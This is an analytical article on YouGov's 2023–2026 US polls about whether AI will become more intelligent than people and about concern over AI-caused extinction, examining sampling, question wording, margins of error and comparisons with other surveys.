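# YouGov's April 2023 US poll on whether AI will become more intelligent than people

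## The question of 3 April 2023 and how Americans answered it

On 3 April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 adults in the United States whether artificial intelligence (AI) would one day be more intelligent than people. A majority, 57%, said this was very or somewhat likely, and 23% said it was unlikely. Another 6% said AI was already more intelligent, and 15% were not sure. YouGov has repeated the question several times since, and the 2023 result is the baseline for the later results.

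The poll followed three weeks of heavy AI news. On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a new version of the technology behind its chatbot ChatGPT. *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) described the release as the newest move in a heated contest among technology companies. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

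In YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2023), a poll of 1,000 adult citizens later in April, 41% said they had heard a lot about AI, 49% a little and 10% nothing at all. Many of the people who gave an opinion on 3 April had therefore probably heard little about AI.

"How likely do you think it is," YouGov asked, "that artificial intelligence (AI) will eventually become more intelligent than people?" Call this the intelligence question. The full distribution, from YouGov's *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will* (2023), adds up to 101% because of rounding:

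| Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 27% |
| Somewhat likely | 30% |
| Not very likely | 14% |
| Not likely at all | 9% |
| AI is already more intelligent than people | 6% |
| Not sure | 15% |

*Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list kept by the research group AI Impacts, gives the same result in condensed form: 57% of respondents said AI was likely to become more intelligent than people, 23% said it was not likely, and 6% said it was already more intelligent.

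The majority is 57% or 63%, depending on whether it includes the 6% who said AI is already more intelligent than people. Read literally, the question is about a future event, so the 57% excludes people who think it has already happened. The 63% includes them because they are the respondents most convinced that machines can outdo people. Both figures are defensible, so they need separate names. The likely share is the 57% who answered "very likely" or "somewhat likely", and the likely-or-already share is the 63% that also includes the "already" answers. Among people who gave any opinion, the likely-or-already share is about 73%.

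The six-point gap is small, but it matters more for comparisons over time, because a respondent who moves from "very likely" to "already" lowers the likely share despite having become more convinced.

### The sample

YouGov runs an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, and chooses from that pool whom to invite. For a probability sample, by contrast, the pollster starts from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all residential addresses in the country, and selects from it at random. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, says that probability samples have been the gold standard for decades, but that online and nonprobability surveys have gained ground as probability sampling grew expensive (AAPOR 2022). According to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, people typically enter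 opt-in samples through sources like banner ads or social media. YouGov's *Methodology* mentions advertising and partnerships with websites, as well as points that panelists earn and can exchange for small sums of money.

Pollsters weight such a sample to make it resemble the country, counting some respondents more and others less until the sample matches the population on chosen traits. If people over 65 were a fifth of all adults but only a tenth of the sample, each of them would count double. The April poll has the form of YouGov's Daily Questions, short sets of topical questions sent to many panelists on most weekdays. YouGov weights the responses to these by age, gender, race, education and political party. Its regular tracking surveys also use past voting and voter registration.

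Neither list includes interest in technology, and that omission is a bigger problem for a question about AI than for most questions. People who answer online surveys for points are presumably more comfortable with computers than people who would never do so, and matching on age and education removes only part of that difference. It is hard to say how this would affect the result, because familiarity might make people more impressed by AI or more aware of its mistakes. YouGov acknowledges in its account of its methods that weighting cannot correct for traits it leaves out.

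The large sample gives the poll a small margin of error, which is the range, usually at 95% confidence, within which sampling chance alone could move a result. ABC News' *Polling methodology standards* gives the usual formula, 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of respondents. The 0.25 represents the worst case, an evenly split population (0.5 × 0.5). For 20,810 people, the formula gives about 0.0068, or ±0.7 percentage points. Weighting widens the range somewhat. For the 1,000 people in the *Emerging Technology* poll, the unadjusted formula gives ±3.1 points, while YouGov reported ±3.4 after adjusting for the weights. If the weights in the larger poll varied about as much, its margin would be roughly ±0.75 points.

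So chance did not produce the majority. But the formula assumes random selection, which YouGov did not use, and it covers only error due to chance. A poll with a tiny margin of error can still be far off. In 2021 the Delphi–Facebook survey collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination, which gives a margin of ±0.2 points by the same formula. By the end of May it put uptake among US adults at 70%. The official figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The Census Bureau's large survey was 14 points too high. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, explain that when a survey is biased, more data shrinks the confidence interval around the wrong number and magnifies the effect of the bias.

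Surveys of vaccination could be checked against an official count. There is no such count of beliefs about AI, so the size of YouGov's error is unknown, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusions. A bias of eight points would cut the "likely" share to 49% and end the majority. Even an error as large as Delphi–Facebook's, with all 17 points moved from "likely" to "not likely", would only bring the two sides level at 40%. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that more Americans expected AI to overtake people than did not. It is a little less safe to conclude that a majority expected it, unless the "already" answers count towards that majority.

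The 6% who said "already" is the least reliable figure in the table. Opt-in samples attract what Pew Research Center calls "bogus respondents", who click through surveys as fast as they can for the reward, and Pew finds that they distort estimates of rare attitudes and behaviors most. If 6% of a sample picked at random among the six answers, they would add one percentage point to each. That would barely change a likely share of 57%, but it would make up a sixth of everyone who said "already". YouGov screens for respondents who answer too quickly or inconsistently, so the real contamination may be smaller.

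### The wording

The word "eventually" sets no date, so a respondent who expected AI to become more intelligent than people by 2030 and one who expected it in 2500 could both answer "very likely". The 57% is therefore compatible with a public that did not expect this in its lifetime. The word also makes "likely" easier to choose than "not likely", which is a claim about the whole of the future. On that reading, the 23% who answered "not likely" is the more striking figure. The answers also do not separate firm expectations from mild ones very well, since "somewhat likely", the most popular choice, could mean a 30% chance to one person and a 70% chance to another.

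The "already" answer seems especially sensitive to phrasing. Just over two weeks later, when YouGov asked about "computers" instead of AI and offered a list of dates, 27% said computers were already more intelligent than people. The two polls differed in several ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them, but some respondents may well have had arithmetic in mind, since a pocket calculator is also a computer.

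"More intelligent" is the vaguest term in the question. Intelligence might mean knowing facts, reasoning through a hard problem, inventing something or reading another person's mood, and Americans rate AI very differently on these. YouGov's *Which tasks will AI do better than human professionals* reports how people expect AI to compare with professionals on 30 tasks in ten years. Translation ranked highest, with 55% expecting AI to be better, while respondents tended to favor humans for tasks that required emotional intelligence, ethical judgment or creative intuition.

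YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, a survey from July 2026, found that opinions of AI at that time also varied by task. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than humans and 18% said it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33% said it was better and 28% worse, while on creativity 25% said it was better and 37% worse. A respondent in 2023 who thought of general knowledge was in effect answering a different question from one who thought of creativity.

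The word "people" could mean the average person, the best experts in each field, or humanity working together. These are very different standards, since a machine could beat most individuals at most things and still fall well short of what all of science can do. But the July 2026 survey suggests that the choice of standard matters less than the choice of ability. In that survey, 33% said AI was better at thinking than the average person and 29% said it was worse, a net score of +4. The net score was +1 for the average college professor and +2 for the average computer programmer. With 1,110 respondents and a margin of about ±4 points, those three results are indistinguishable. Scores were much higher for the young, at +27 for a high school student and +45 for a toddler, and for some politicians, such as Donald Trump at +33, though answers about politicians partly followed party lines. Those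 higher scores matter less here because hardly anyone reads "people" as meaning toddlers or presidents.

Respondents may not have a clear picture of how a professor's thinking differs from anyone else's. The survey also did not test the most demanding reading, which is humanity as a whole. YouGov has since written at least one question that is narrower because it names both the ability and the people. That question, in its *Daily results*, is whether AI will solve math problems that "the best human mathematicians" cannot.

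The order of the answers may matter too. YouGov's 2023 results list "already" after the four degrees of likelihood. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which repeats the question word for word, "It already is" comes first. If respondents saw the options in those orders, the later version made "already" easier to notice and pick, which is a reason for some caution in comparing that answer across waves.

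The poll was well designed in one respect, because the intelligence question came first of three. YouGov's wording of the second, about a six-month pause in some AI development, mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". The third asked about AI causing the end of the human race. YouGov later changed the order and wording of its questions, partly out of worry that such language had primed people against AI, but it could not have affected their answers to a question that came before it. News coverage could have primed them, because the letter refers to "human-competitive intelligence" and anyone who had followed the coverage came to the poll with that comparison in mind.

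Contemporary accounts of the poll give only national totals for the intelligence question, with no breakdowns by age, sex, party, region or income. The sample of 20,810 would have been most useful for such breakdowns. A group that made up a tenth of it would have had about 2,080 members and, on the simple formula, a margin of error of about ±2 points, which is smaller than most polls have for the whole country. YouGov did report a strong age effect from this poll on worry about extinction, with older Americans less worried than younger ones. That is not evidence that younger Americans were also more likely to expect AI to become more intelligent than people, since a person can expect that without worrying about it.

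## The extinction questions and YouGov's second poll

After the intelligence question, YouGov asked the same 20,810 people about a pause in AI development and then about human extinction. For the pause question, it said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter, citing fears for society and humanity, and then asked respondents whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" (YouGov, 2023). A pause was supported by 69% (41% strongly, 28% somewhat) and opposed by 13%, while 18% were not sure.

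The last question (the "extinction-concern question") was how concerned people were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". According to YouGov (2023), 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. Another 23% were not very concerned, 17% were not concerned at all and 13% were not sure.

The pause question described the people who wanted a pause and their reasons but left out everyone who disagreed, so respondents new to the subject saw only one side. It also came directly before the extinction-concern question, so everyone who answered that question had just read about technology leaders' fears for humanity. The extinction-concern question itself treated extinction by AI as a real possibility, and someone who thought the idea absurd could say only that they were not concerned.

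Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization that ran its own US poll on AI later that month, pointed out that "concerned" is ambiguous, a problem that reordering the questions could not fix. The word can refer to how likely people think an outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million can sincerely say they are very concerned, because the outcome would be so terrible.

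### The redesigned poll

YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April, changing the questionnaire in response to feedback on the first. According to YouGov, the new version left out the intelligence question and moved the question about a pause to after the extinction questions. YouGov first asked how likely the human race was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or one million years, and how concerned people were about that, whatever the cause. AI was first mentioned after these questions, as one of nine possible causes. YouGov asked respondents how likely AI was to end humanity and, unless they answered that this was impossible, how concerned they were about it.

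The results hardly changed. This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again a total of 46%. 10% said it was impossible for AI to end the human race. YouGov also mentions a poll by another company, Conjointly, with similar results.

If the pause question had frightened many people into their answers on 3 April, concern should have fallen without it. But this is weaker evidence than an experiment would have given, because YouGov made all its changes at once, and changes that push in opposite directions can cancel out. Asking several questions about human extinction, including from nuclear weapons and pandemics, could easily have raised concern. A better design would have asked half the sample the pause question first and the other half the extinction-concern question first. With a margin of error of about three points, the second poll could also have missed a small effect.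 Still, the pause text could explain a large part of the original 46% only if the new design made up for its absence almost exactly, which seems unlikely.

The "impossible" answer probably made little difference to the total, because people who think AI cannot end humanity had little reason to say they were concerned. On 3 April they could say they were not concerned at all, as 17% of respondents did. The answer is more useful for showing that only one in ten ruled the idea out.

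### Support for a pause

YouGov did run a proper experiment on the pause question, randomly giving each respondent one of three versions. The shortest asked only whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause, without mentioning the letter, and 57% supported it while 22% opposed it. With the original wording, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it. The third version added to the original text that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large social and economic benefits, and 60% supported the pause while 20% opposed it.

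YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. The figures are consistent with that, but only about 333 people saw each version, so the difference between any two versions has a margin of error of roughly ±7.5 points. The one-sided wording might have raised support by as much as 11 points over the neutral wording, or not at all. A safer conclusion is that a majority supported a pause under every version, including the one that mentioned neither a letter nor technology leaders. Rethink Priorities, whose wording mentioned technology leaders on both sides, still found 51% support.

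Support for the original wording fell from 69% in the first poll to 61% in the second. The wording was identical, and chance is unlikely to explain a drop of that size. YouGov notes that the first poll came shortly after the letter's release, so support may have faded as the news did. The two polls also covered somewhat different populations. There is no sign that the long run of questions about extinction made a pause more popular, though that is the effect one would expect, if any.

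### AI among nine causes of extinction

The second poll also made it possible to compare AI with other threats. These are the shares of adult citizens who were very or somewhat concerned about each one ending the human race:

| Possible cause | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| A pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| Artificial intelligence | 46% |
| An act of God | 42% |
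| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

AI came fifth, well behind nuclear weapons but not far behind climate change. It would be a mistake to read too much into the word "concerned". Even at the bottom of the table, a quarter of adult citizens were at least somewhat concerned that aliens would wipe out humanity. Ten percent were concerned about all nine causes, and they make up more than a fifth of the people who were concerned about AI. Some of them may be anxious about everything, while others probably agreed with every item YouGov listed.

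Concern about AI was twice as common among adults under 30 (60%) as among those 65 and older (30%). The age gap was about as large for climate change, asteroids and alien invasion, but YouGov found no age difference for nuclear weapons or world war. Part of the reason for the gap is that younger people thought extinction more likely. Thirty percent of those under 30 thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of those 65 and older.

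Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%). These figures don't show that using AI makes people afraid of it. Young people are probably heavier users, so the age gap may account for some of the difference between users and non-users, and people who find AI impressive might both use it more and fear it more. Frequent users were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause, but also more likely to oppose one, because far fewer of them were unsure.

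### Prompted and unprompted answers

Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. That is lower than the figure for each of the top five causes in the table. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned that nuclear weapons could end humanity should also be concerned about humanity ending. Yet at least 23% of the sample were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity but not about the end of humanity in general. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it.

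The gap for AI is only three points, which could be chance. But 83% were at least somewhat concerned about one or more of the nine causes, nearly twice the 43% who were concerned when YouGov named none. Naming a cause gives people something to picture, and that alone seems to lead many of them to say they are concerned. So mentioning AI may have produced part of the 46%. The second poll could not remove this effect, because it also had to name AI.

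In Britain, YouGov has asked people to choose among causes instead of rating each one. It asked which items on a list "are the most likely to cause human extinction" (YouGov, 2022), and respondents could select up to three. The 2023 survey sampled 2,076 adults on 31 May and 1 June (Field, 2023, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*). The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, had just published a statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Even so, only 17% chose "robots/artificial intelligence", up from 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022 (YouGov, 2023). More people chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

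Much of the gap between 46% and 17% is presumably because respondents could choose only three threats. A person can be concerned about AI and still think three other things more dangerous, and AI's fifth place in the American table suggests that many people do. Nationality probably matters less, since 16% of US citizens chose AI and 55% chose nuclear war when YouGov asked them the same question in August 2025. A month later, the figures in YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) were 12% and 51%.

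Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, used an open question instead of a list. In a Rethink Priorities survey between 31 July and 2 August 2024, they asked 1,452 British adults to type in the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand. They estimate that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. They also cite a study by the Existential Risk Observatory in which about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI in answer to a similar open question.

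A smaller share of people named AI when they had no list to choose from, while larger shares named climate change and pandemics. The nuclear threat also fell, from 55% to 42%, but Elsey and Moss counted answers about war in general separately, and 75% of people named either nuclear threats or war. Climate change rose from 38% in YouGov's survey to 58%, which Elsey and Moss think is partly because nearly all their respondents gave three answers, while most of YouGov's seem to have given two. Giving more answers should have raised AI's share too, but it fell by almost half. Elsey and Moss offer two speculative explanations: people may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible when they see it on a list, or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly. The 100-year limit, which YouGov's question did not have, might also have led some people to leave AI out, though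 asteroids and other cosmic events still rose from 20% to 25%.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, took the 46% "at face value" in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* and suggested that it might worry less about sounding like science fiction. That may be right when somebody has already raised the subject, but the open answers suggest that few people would raise it themselves.

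### What "concerned" meant

The second poll did not ask people what they meant by "concerned", but it contains some clues, because YouGov also asked how likely each cause was to end humanity. For AI, 44% said at least somewhat likely (17% "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely", according to Rethink Priorities). Almost the same share were concerned, so perhaps people treated the two questions as one. But matching totals do not show that the same people gave both answers, and the shares match less closely for the other causes. An act of God was considered at least somewhat likely to end humanity by 62%, but only 42% were concerned about it, so at least a fifth of the sample thought it likely without being concerned. Believers may not dread it. In YouGov's September 2025 poll, 46% expected the end of the world as predicted in the Book of Revelation, while 52% of all respondents said that thinking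 about the end of the world made them feel neither excited nor scared.

For most people, "concerned" probably reflected both how likely they thought extinction was and how much they dreaded it, though the poll can't separate the two. AI ranked higher by concern than by likelihood, so people were not just reporting probabilities. Nuclear weapons led both rankings, with 70% calling them at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but AI was only seventh of the nine by likelihood, behind asteroids and acts of God. If people had been reporting only how bad the outcome would be, AI and nuclear weapons should have scored about the same on concern, since extinction is equally final whichever causes it. They were 20 points apart, and the "impossible" answer can explain at most ten of those points, because only 10% chose it for AI.

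The likelihood figure is also hard to interpret. As Rethink Priorities noted, the question had no time limit, so some of the 44% may have been thinking of the very distant future. When YouGov asked about extinction from any cause within specific periods, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within a decade and 51% within a millennium.

There is little reason to think that nearly half of Americans felt anxious about extinction by AI in April 2023. In Rethink Priorities' poll that month, 72% worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. A gap between belief and worry remained three years later. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters polled in May and June 2026 thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% counted AI among their two most important issues.

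## The same question in 2024, 2025 and 2026

Since April 2023, YouGov has published results from three more polls that asked the intelligence question with the same wording, each as part of a longer survey about AI. The table combines the 2023 results with those in YouGov (2024), YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

| | 3 April 2023 | 14–18 March 2024 | 5–7 March 2025 | 31 March–2 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
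| Respondents | 20,810 adults | 1,073 adult citizens | 1,132 adult citizens | 1,099 adult citizens |
| Already more intelligent | 6% | 14% | 13% | 10% |
| Very likely | 27% | 22% | 25% | 20% |
| Somewhat likely | 30% | 22% | 22% | 24% |
| Not very likely | 14% | 15% | 15% | 13% |
| Not likely at all | 9% | 8% | 9% | 14% |
| Not sure | 15% | 18% | 17% | 19% |
| **Likely share** | 57% | 44% | 47% | 44% |
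| **Likely-or-already share** | 63% | 58% | 60% | 54% |

The likely share fell 13 points in the first year and has barely moved since. The likely-or-already share fell only five points that year, and most of its decline came after March 2025, so quoting only the likely share puts the change in the wrong year.

Despite the 13-point drop, the share who said AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than people was 23% in both 2023 and 2024. "Already" gained eight points and "not sure" gained three. The other two points come from rounding, since the 2023 answers add up to 101% and the 2024 answers to 99%. YouGov's article on the 2024 wave reported the 44% and the 14% separately and did not compare either with 2023.

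There seem to be no other published waves, so the series ends on 2 April 2026. YouGov (2025) describes a survey from June 2025 without giving a result for the intelligence question, and the question does not appear in the published results of YouGov's AI polls of 8–11 August and 14–16 August that year. YouGov did not report more than 60 questions from each of those August polls, so it may have asked this one without publishing the result. YouGov asked different questions in July 2026, about how well AI thinks, and in November 2026, about whether it will outdo the best mathematicians.

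### How large a change has to be

YouGov reports margins of error of ±3.9, ±4 and ±3.8 points for the three later waves. These allow for weighting, which multiplies the simple margin by √(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the weights (which average one). In 2026, s was 0.809, which raises the simple margin of 2.96 points to the reported 3.8.

Chance can affect both waves in a comparison, so the margin of error for the change is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For 2025 and 2026, that is √(4² + 3.8²), or about 5.5 points. Adding the two margins would be too cautious, because the errors are independent and will rarely both be large and in opposite directions. The first wave was so large that it adds almost nothing to the margin of any comparison.

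| Comparison | Change in likely-or-already share | Margin for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | −5 | ±4.0 |
| 2023 to 2025 | −3 | ±4.1 |
| 2023 to 2026 | −9 | ±3.9 |
| 2024 to 2025 | +2 | ±5.6 |
| 2024 to 2026 | −4 | ±5.4 |
| 2025 to 2026 | −6 | ±5.5 |

The fall from 2023 to 2026 is far too large to be chance, but its timing is much less clear. The 2025 result does not differ significantly from the 2023 result, so a slow decline over three years fits the data about as well as no change until 2025 and then a drop.

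The change from 2025 to 2026 only just exceeds its margin of error, and rounding makes it less certain. Each share is the sum of three rounded percentages, so it could be off by as much as 1.5 points, though an error that large is unlikely. Averaging the 2024 and 2025 waves gives a steadier baseline of 59%. The five-point fall from that baseline to 54% in 2026 also only just exceeds its margin of error of 4.7 points.

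The share answering "not likely at all" changed more clearly, rising from 9% to 14% between 2025 and 2026. The margin for this change is only about ±3.5 points, because margins are smaller for shares far from 50%. The evidence that firm disbelief grew is therefore better than the evidence that the overall expectation fell. It still calls for some caution, because the largest of six changes will often look impressive when picked out afterwards.

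### What else changed after 2023

The formula accounts only for chance. YouGov also changed the population it surveyed, the questionnaire and apparently the order of the answer options between the first and second waves.

The first poll covered all adults, while the later ones covered only adult citizens, but this can't explain much of the drop from 63% to 58%. Even if noncitizens were a tenth of all adults, which is more than their real share, 108% of them would have had to answer "likely" or "already" to account for the whole drop.

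The order of the answers probably matters more. In all three later waves, "already" comes first in the published list, where it is easier to notice than in fifth place. That could explain much of the eight-point rise in "already", and therefore much of the fall in the likely share, even if nobody changed their mind. But the new order can't explain the fall in the likely-or-already share, because moving "already" to the top should have raised that share if it had any effect.

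Part of the rise in "already" may still be real. According to a headline linked in YouGov (2026), the share of Americans who rate computers as more intelligent than people has doubled since 2022.

The change in the questionnaire is the best candidate to explain the rest of the early drop. In 2023 the intelligence question came first of three. In 2024 it was 18th in the published list, after questions on AI's effects on jobs, schools and the economy. Just before it, YouGov asked how much people trusted AI to make unbiased and ethical decisions and to provide accurate information. More than half had little or no trust in it to make unbiased decisions. Thinking about AI's shortcomings may well make people less ready to say that it will surpass us, and more likely to answer "not sure".

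The news could have had the same effect. YouGov ran the first poll when attention to GPT-4 and the open letter was at its height, and support for a pause fell by eight points within about a week of that poll. Expectations of AI may have fallen in a similar way, but there is no second reading from 2023 to confirm this.

The 2025 and 2026 polls covered the same population and listed the answers in the same order, but the preceding questions changed again, which weakens the comparison between them. The intelligence question was seventh in the published list in 2025 and 22nd in 2026. Two of the earlier questions in 2026 asked people to compare AI with professionals at a range of tasks, now and in ten years. On 18 of the 22 tasks, more people said AI was currently worse than said it was better. Respondents who had just rated AI at therapy, surgery and stand-up comedy had a new reason to answer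 "not likely at all", and that alone might be enough to produce a six-point drop.

### Differences between groups

For the 2025 and 2026 waves, YouGov published crosstabs, which are tables that break an answer down by group. These are the likely-or-already shares:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Respondents in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 66% | 55% | 531, 533 |
| Women | 55% | 53% | 600, 566 |
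| Aged 18–29 | 60% | 51% | 280, 283 |
| Aged 30–44 | 65% | 51% | 204, 295 |
| Aged 45–64 | 58% | 61% | 378, 312 |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% | 49% | 269, 209 |
| Democrats | 62% | 59% | 389, 362 |
| Independents | 58% | 52% | 431, 428 |
| Republicans | 60% | 53% | 311, 309 |
| Family income under $50,000 | 64% | 56% | 447, 411 |
| $50,000–100,000 | 57% | 55% | 358, 305 |
| $100,000 or more | 67% | 58% | 205, 254 |

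The 11-point gap between men and women in 2025 is larger than chance alone would usually produce. It mostly reflects that more women were unsure (21%, compared with 12% of men). Women were barely more skeptical, as 24% of them and 22% of men said AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than people.

By 2026 the gap between men and women had nearly closed, because the men's figure fell by 11 points and the women's by two. Each change has a margin of error of about ±8 points. The difference between the two changes is nine points, with a margin of about ±11, so men's and women's views may have changed by the same amount.

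These tables support only weak conclusions about subgroups. For example, people aged 30 to 44 had the highest figure in 2025, but people aged 45 to 64 did in 2026. For a group of 200 to 400 respondents, the margin of error is roughly ±7 to ±9 points in a single wave and ±10 to ±12 for a change between waves. Smaller groups have wider margins. Among Black respondents, the share fell from 69% to 48%, but only about 150 of them answered each time. The two waves have about 20 groups in common, so on average one of them would show a change beyond its margin even if nobody's views had changed.

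There was no clear party divide in either year. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was two points in 2025 and six in 2026, within the margin of error of about ten. The share answering "not likely at all" may be an exception. It rose from 9% to 18% among Republicans and stayed at 9% among Democrats. The Republican increase exceeds its margin of error of about seven points, but searching a large table can turn up a change this big by chance. The same pattern appears among 2024 Trump and Harris voters, but they are mostly the same respondents, so it is not independent evidence.

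Income made little difference to the total in 2026, but it affected which answer people chose. Only 4% of those with family incomes of $100,000 or more said "already", compared with 14% of those below $50,000. The richer group chose "very likely" more often. This is another reason to compare groups by the likely-or-already share.

### Concern about extinction recovered

YouGov has asked its question about concern over extinction more often than its question about intelligence. Besides the waves already mentioned, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives a result from November 2023, and the trade publication MarketingProfs reported one from late 2024.

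| Date | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | | | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
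| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

By the same method, the fall from 46% to 37% and the rise back to 45% are both real. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 would be borderline on its own, but the 2026 result supports it.

Between March 2025 and spring 2026, concern about extinction rose by eight points, while the share saying AI is likely to become more intelligent than people, or already is, fell by six. The gap between the two shares narrowed from 23 points to nine. YouGov asked both questions in each survey, so the opposite changes are not due to the questions going to different samples. They are odd if people fear extinction because they expect AI to outsmart them.

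Perhaps they mostly fear dangers that don't require AI to be more intelligent than people. Concern about two such dangers grew between the two surveys. The share who were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making rose from 47% to 57%, and the share very concerned about worsening mental health problems rose from 33% to 43%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In it, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill noted that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. This seems to me the most plausible explanation, though YouGov did not ask people how they thought AI might end the human race.

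Expectations of AI may also have fallen. When YouGov asked in August 2025 how AI would compare with professionals in ten years, 57% expected it to be better at translating. In spring 2026, 45% did. The share expecting AI to be better also fell for 19 of the other 21 tasks and rose for none. But half of the fall for translation was matched by a rise in "not sure" rather than "worse". YouGov also reversed the order of its questions, so that in 2026 people rated AI's present abilities before its future ones.

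If expectations did cool, the reason is probably not that people used AI and were disappointed. The share of respondents using AI tools at least weekly rose from 28% to 37% between the 2025 and 2026 waves, but in YouGov's July 2026 survey, frequent users were more likely than others to rate AI's reasoning above humans'.

The share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 40% in March 2025 to 46% in spring 2026. A growing dislike of AI could explain both trends, if people who dislike it are reluctant to call it intelligent and quick to call it dangerous. But in 2026 Democrats were more negative than Republicans about AI's effects on society (51% against 41%) and, if anything, more likely to expect it to surpass people, which is evidence against this explanation.

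Politics may explain more of the rise in concern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals grew from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. In the same month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Answers to the intelligence question had shown no such divide by that spring. Without a later wave, it is unclear whether liberals have since come to expect more of AI as well as fear it more.

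## Polls that asked about it in other words, and what AI can do now

Within three weeks of YouGov's first poll, Rethink Priorities asked a different sample of 2,444 US adults almost the same question: how likely they thought it was that AI would ultimately become more intelligent than people. From their answers, it estimated that 67% of the population thought this at least moderately likely, including about 40% who thought it at least highly likely. Another 15% thought it not at all likely, which leaves roughly 18% for "slightly likely" and any other answers.

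The 67% is hard to compare directly with the 57% who chose a "likely" answer in YouGov's poll, because the scales were different. YouGov offered two answers on the likely side and two on the unlikely side. On Rethink Priorities' scale, "moderately likely" seems to have been the midpoint, which people without a firm view often choose. About 27% chose it. Without them the figure drops to 40%, so the same survey could be reported as showing that two-thirds of Americans expect AI to overtake people or that most don't firmly expect it.

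Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and estimated national opinion using multilevel regression and poststratification. This method estimates how answers vary with traits such as age, education, party and state, then applies those estimates to the known number of people of each type in the population. The researchers also checked whether heavy internet users had skewed the results, and found that weighting by internet use made little difference. This doesn't show how the roughly 7% of adults who never go online would have answered, but it makes it less likely that YouGov's majority came from a panel unusually comfortable with technology.

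Older people were much more skeptical than younger ones that AI would become more intelligent than people. YouGov's later, smaller waves do not clearly show this age pattern. Women were more skeptical than men, but also more supportive of pausing AI development.

Adding a date to the question about extinction made a large difference. In YouGov's undated version, 44% called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities found that 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50. When respondents had to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI, 8% a pandemic and 42% nuclear war. On average, respondents guessed that 18% of other Americans thought extinction by AI within ten years at least moderately likely, twice the actual 9%. Some people may have hidden this belief for fear of looking unhinged, or respondents may just have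 guessed badly.

The survey also helps explain why, in YouGov's later waves, concern about extinction rose while fewer people expected AI to become more intelligent than us. Everyday worry about AI was most closely associated with expecting it to do more harm than good, less closely with expecting extinction, and less closely still with expecting superhuman intelligence. People can evidently worry about AI without believing it will become smarter than they are.

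### Adding a date or a definition

In 2018 GovAI, an AI governance research group, asked 2,000 Americans to forecast "high-level machine intelligence". It defined this as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent put the chance at 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

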